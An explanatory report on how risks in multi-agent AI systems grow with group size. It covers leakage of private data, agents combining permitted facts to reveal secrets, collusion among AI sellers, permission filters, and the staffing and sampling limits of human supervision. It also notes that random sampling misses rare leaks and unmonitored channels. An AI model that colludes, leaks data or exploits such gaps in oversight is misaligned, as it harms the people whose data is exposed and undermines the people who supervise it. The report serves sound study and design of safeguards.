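For some tasks, keeping agents apart does not reduce output. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the shared project, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because their agents kept to their own files. All the games were poor, however, so the share of changes merged reflects how smoothly the agents cooperated more than how good their results were.

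A firm can also put more steps between the payroll agent and an agent that writes to outsiders. Adding steps reduced leakage in MAMA's chains of four and six agents. But each agent in between might also read Anna's salary, so the extra steps protect it better from outsiders than from others in the firm.

The trade-off between protection and its drawbacks is best measured for limits on who may read what. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that detects a private item, checks whether the recipient has permission to see it, and alters it only if the recipient does not. The table shows what happened to forbidden and permitted disclosures.

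| Protection | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | all |
| Remove every private item detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Check the recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Removing everything protected only slightly more information but blocked most of what the agents were allowed to share. Of the disclosures that got past the recipient check, 95.5 per cent involved items that the filter had failed to detect. These figures don't measure whether the check works equally well with more agents.

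A filter that checks one item at a time also can't stop an agent from combining permitted facts, as in John's case. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, finds only one kind of mechanism, information-flow control, that addresses both such combinations and inferences across a whole session. It tracks where data came from and restricts where anything derived from it may go. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 172,949 pairs of agents' views and found no pair that, when combined, revealed a secret neither view contained. That is reassuring for ordinary office tasks, but Patil and colleagues found many such cases when they designed scenarios around them.

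The evidence for mixing models is weak. Kohli measured panels of every size up to nine and found little benefit beyond five. When Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on a web-browsing task, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion among AI sellers either.

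Message limits have even less support. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that performance levels off at about 0.4 messages per turn, but their three kinds of communicating team differed mainly in the number of turns. Multiplying messages per turn by turns gives 10.6 to 10.8 messages per task for all three, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when agents send fewer messages. Chu and Shen limited message length, but they measured accuracy rather than leakage.

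Pavlova and Tanaka tested the safeguard of informing a fixed share of the group with up to 128 agents. It lost much of its effect in larger groups, so any of these measures may work less well as a system grows.

### The work left for people

People can supervise agents, the links between them or the messages they send. The table shows how many full-time staff each approach would need if every check took one minute and everyone worked eight hours a day.

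| One check a day for | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Each link, four links per agent | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Each link, complete graph | 0.09 | 10 | 1,041 |
| Each message, one a day from every agent to every other | 0.19 | 21 | 2,081 |

The number of turns may also grow faster than the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns rise roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. It predicts about 157 turns per task with ten agents, compared with 7 for one. The curve combines different forms of organisation and is based on small teams, so it is a rough guide at best.

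A supervisor who can't read every message can read a random sample. A sample of 500 messages can estimate a 10 per cent error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points, whether the system sends ten thousand messages a day or a million. Sampling also works well for detecting habits that many copies of a model share, because checking a few copies reveals what the rest are doing.

Random sampling is much worse at finding a single serious event. If one message contains Anna's salary, a random sample of 500 has a 50 per cent chance of including it when there are 1,000 messages, but a 0.05 per cent chance when there are a million. Combinations of messages are even harder to find. A supervisor who reads a random 1 per cent of messages has a one in a million chance of seeing all three answers that exposed John. Reading whole conversations would help if the answers were in the same one. Sampling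 the approved channels will also miss any board that the supervisor doesn't know about.

Targeted sampling can do better. In the longer conversations that Ogundoyin and Ikram tested, a private item appeared in 25.9 per cent of turns where one agent asked another for confirmation, but in fewer than 3 per cent of turns of any other kind. These requests made up 8 per cent of all turns but 58 per cent of the turns that contained a private item. The researchers had scripted the mix of turns, so a firm would need to find out which messages are riskiest in its own system.

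### A proper test of scaling

To measure how risk grows with the number of agents, researchers need to test systems of widely different sizes. A 20 per cent error in the ratio of the harms measured at two sizes changes the estimated growth exponent by about 0.45 when the sizes are four and six agents, but by only 0.04 when they are 10 and 1,000. Researchers also need to test sizes in between, such as 30, 100 and 300, to find a peak or a threshold. Flint and colleagues likewise call for tests at many sizes.

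One could start with ten agents, each linked to the other nine and sending one message per link in every round. Larger groups could then keep links per agent, messages per agent, both or neither at the original level.

| What the researchers hold fixed | Links per agent, n = 1,000 | Messages per agent per round | All messages per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links and messages | 9 | 9 | 9,000 |
| Messages only | 999 | 9 | 9,000 |
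| Links only | 9 | 999 | 999,000 |
| Neither | 999 | 999 | 999,000 |

With ten agents, all four conditions are the same system, so any difference at larger sizes comes from the extra links or messages. If harm grows faster than the number of agents even when links and messages stay fixed, the cause must be something else, such as agents imitating one another. Groups of agents that never communicate would provide the baseline for independent failures.

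When researchers vary the number of agents, they should keep the number of private files per agent the same, and in a separate set of runs keep the total number of files fixed. They should also record the distance between the agents that hold secrets and those that receive them, because it grows with the number of agents even when the number of links per agent doesn't. Running every condition with copies of one model and again with a mix of models would show how much the results depend on shared errors.

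Detecting rare harms takes many runs. If no group colludes in 20 runs, the true rate of collusion could still be as high as 14 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without collusion. At 200 tokens per message, the messages in 300 ten-round runs of the largest condition would total about 600 billion tokens, compared with about 5 billion when links and messages are both fixed. Researchers might therefore have to limit the conditions that use the most tokens to a few hundred agents.

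The results should include the harm per agent, the total harm and the share of runs with any harm, because one of these can rise while another falls. The same can happen with token use. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total token use kept rising as the team grew.

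A simulation may still miss what happens in a real firm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible damage, and comparing simulations with observations of the system in use. A firm with ten agents could use invented personnel files to measure leaks at 10, 30 and 100 agents before it gives real files to a larger group.
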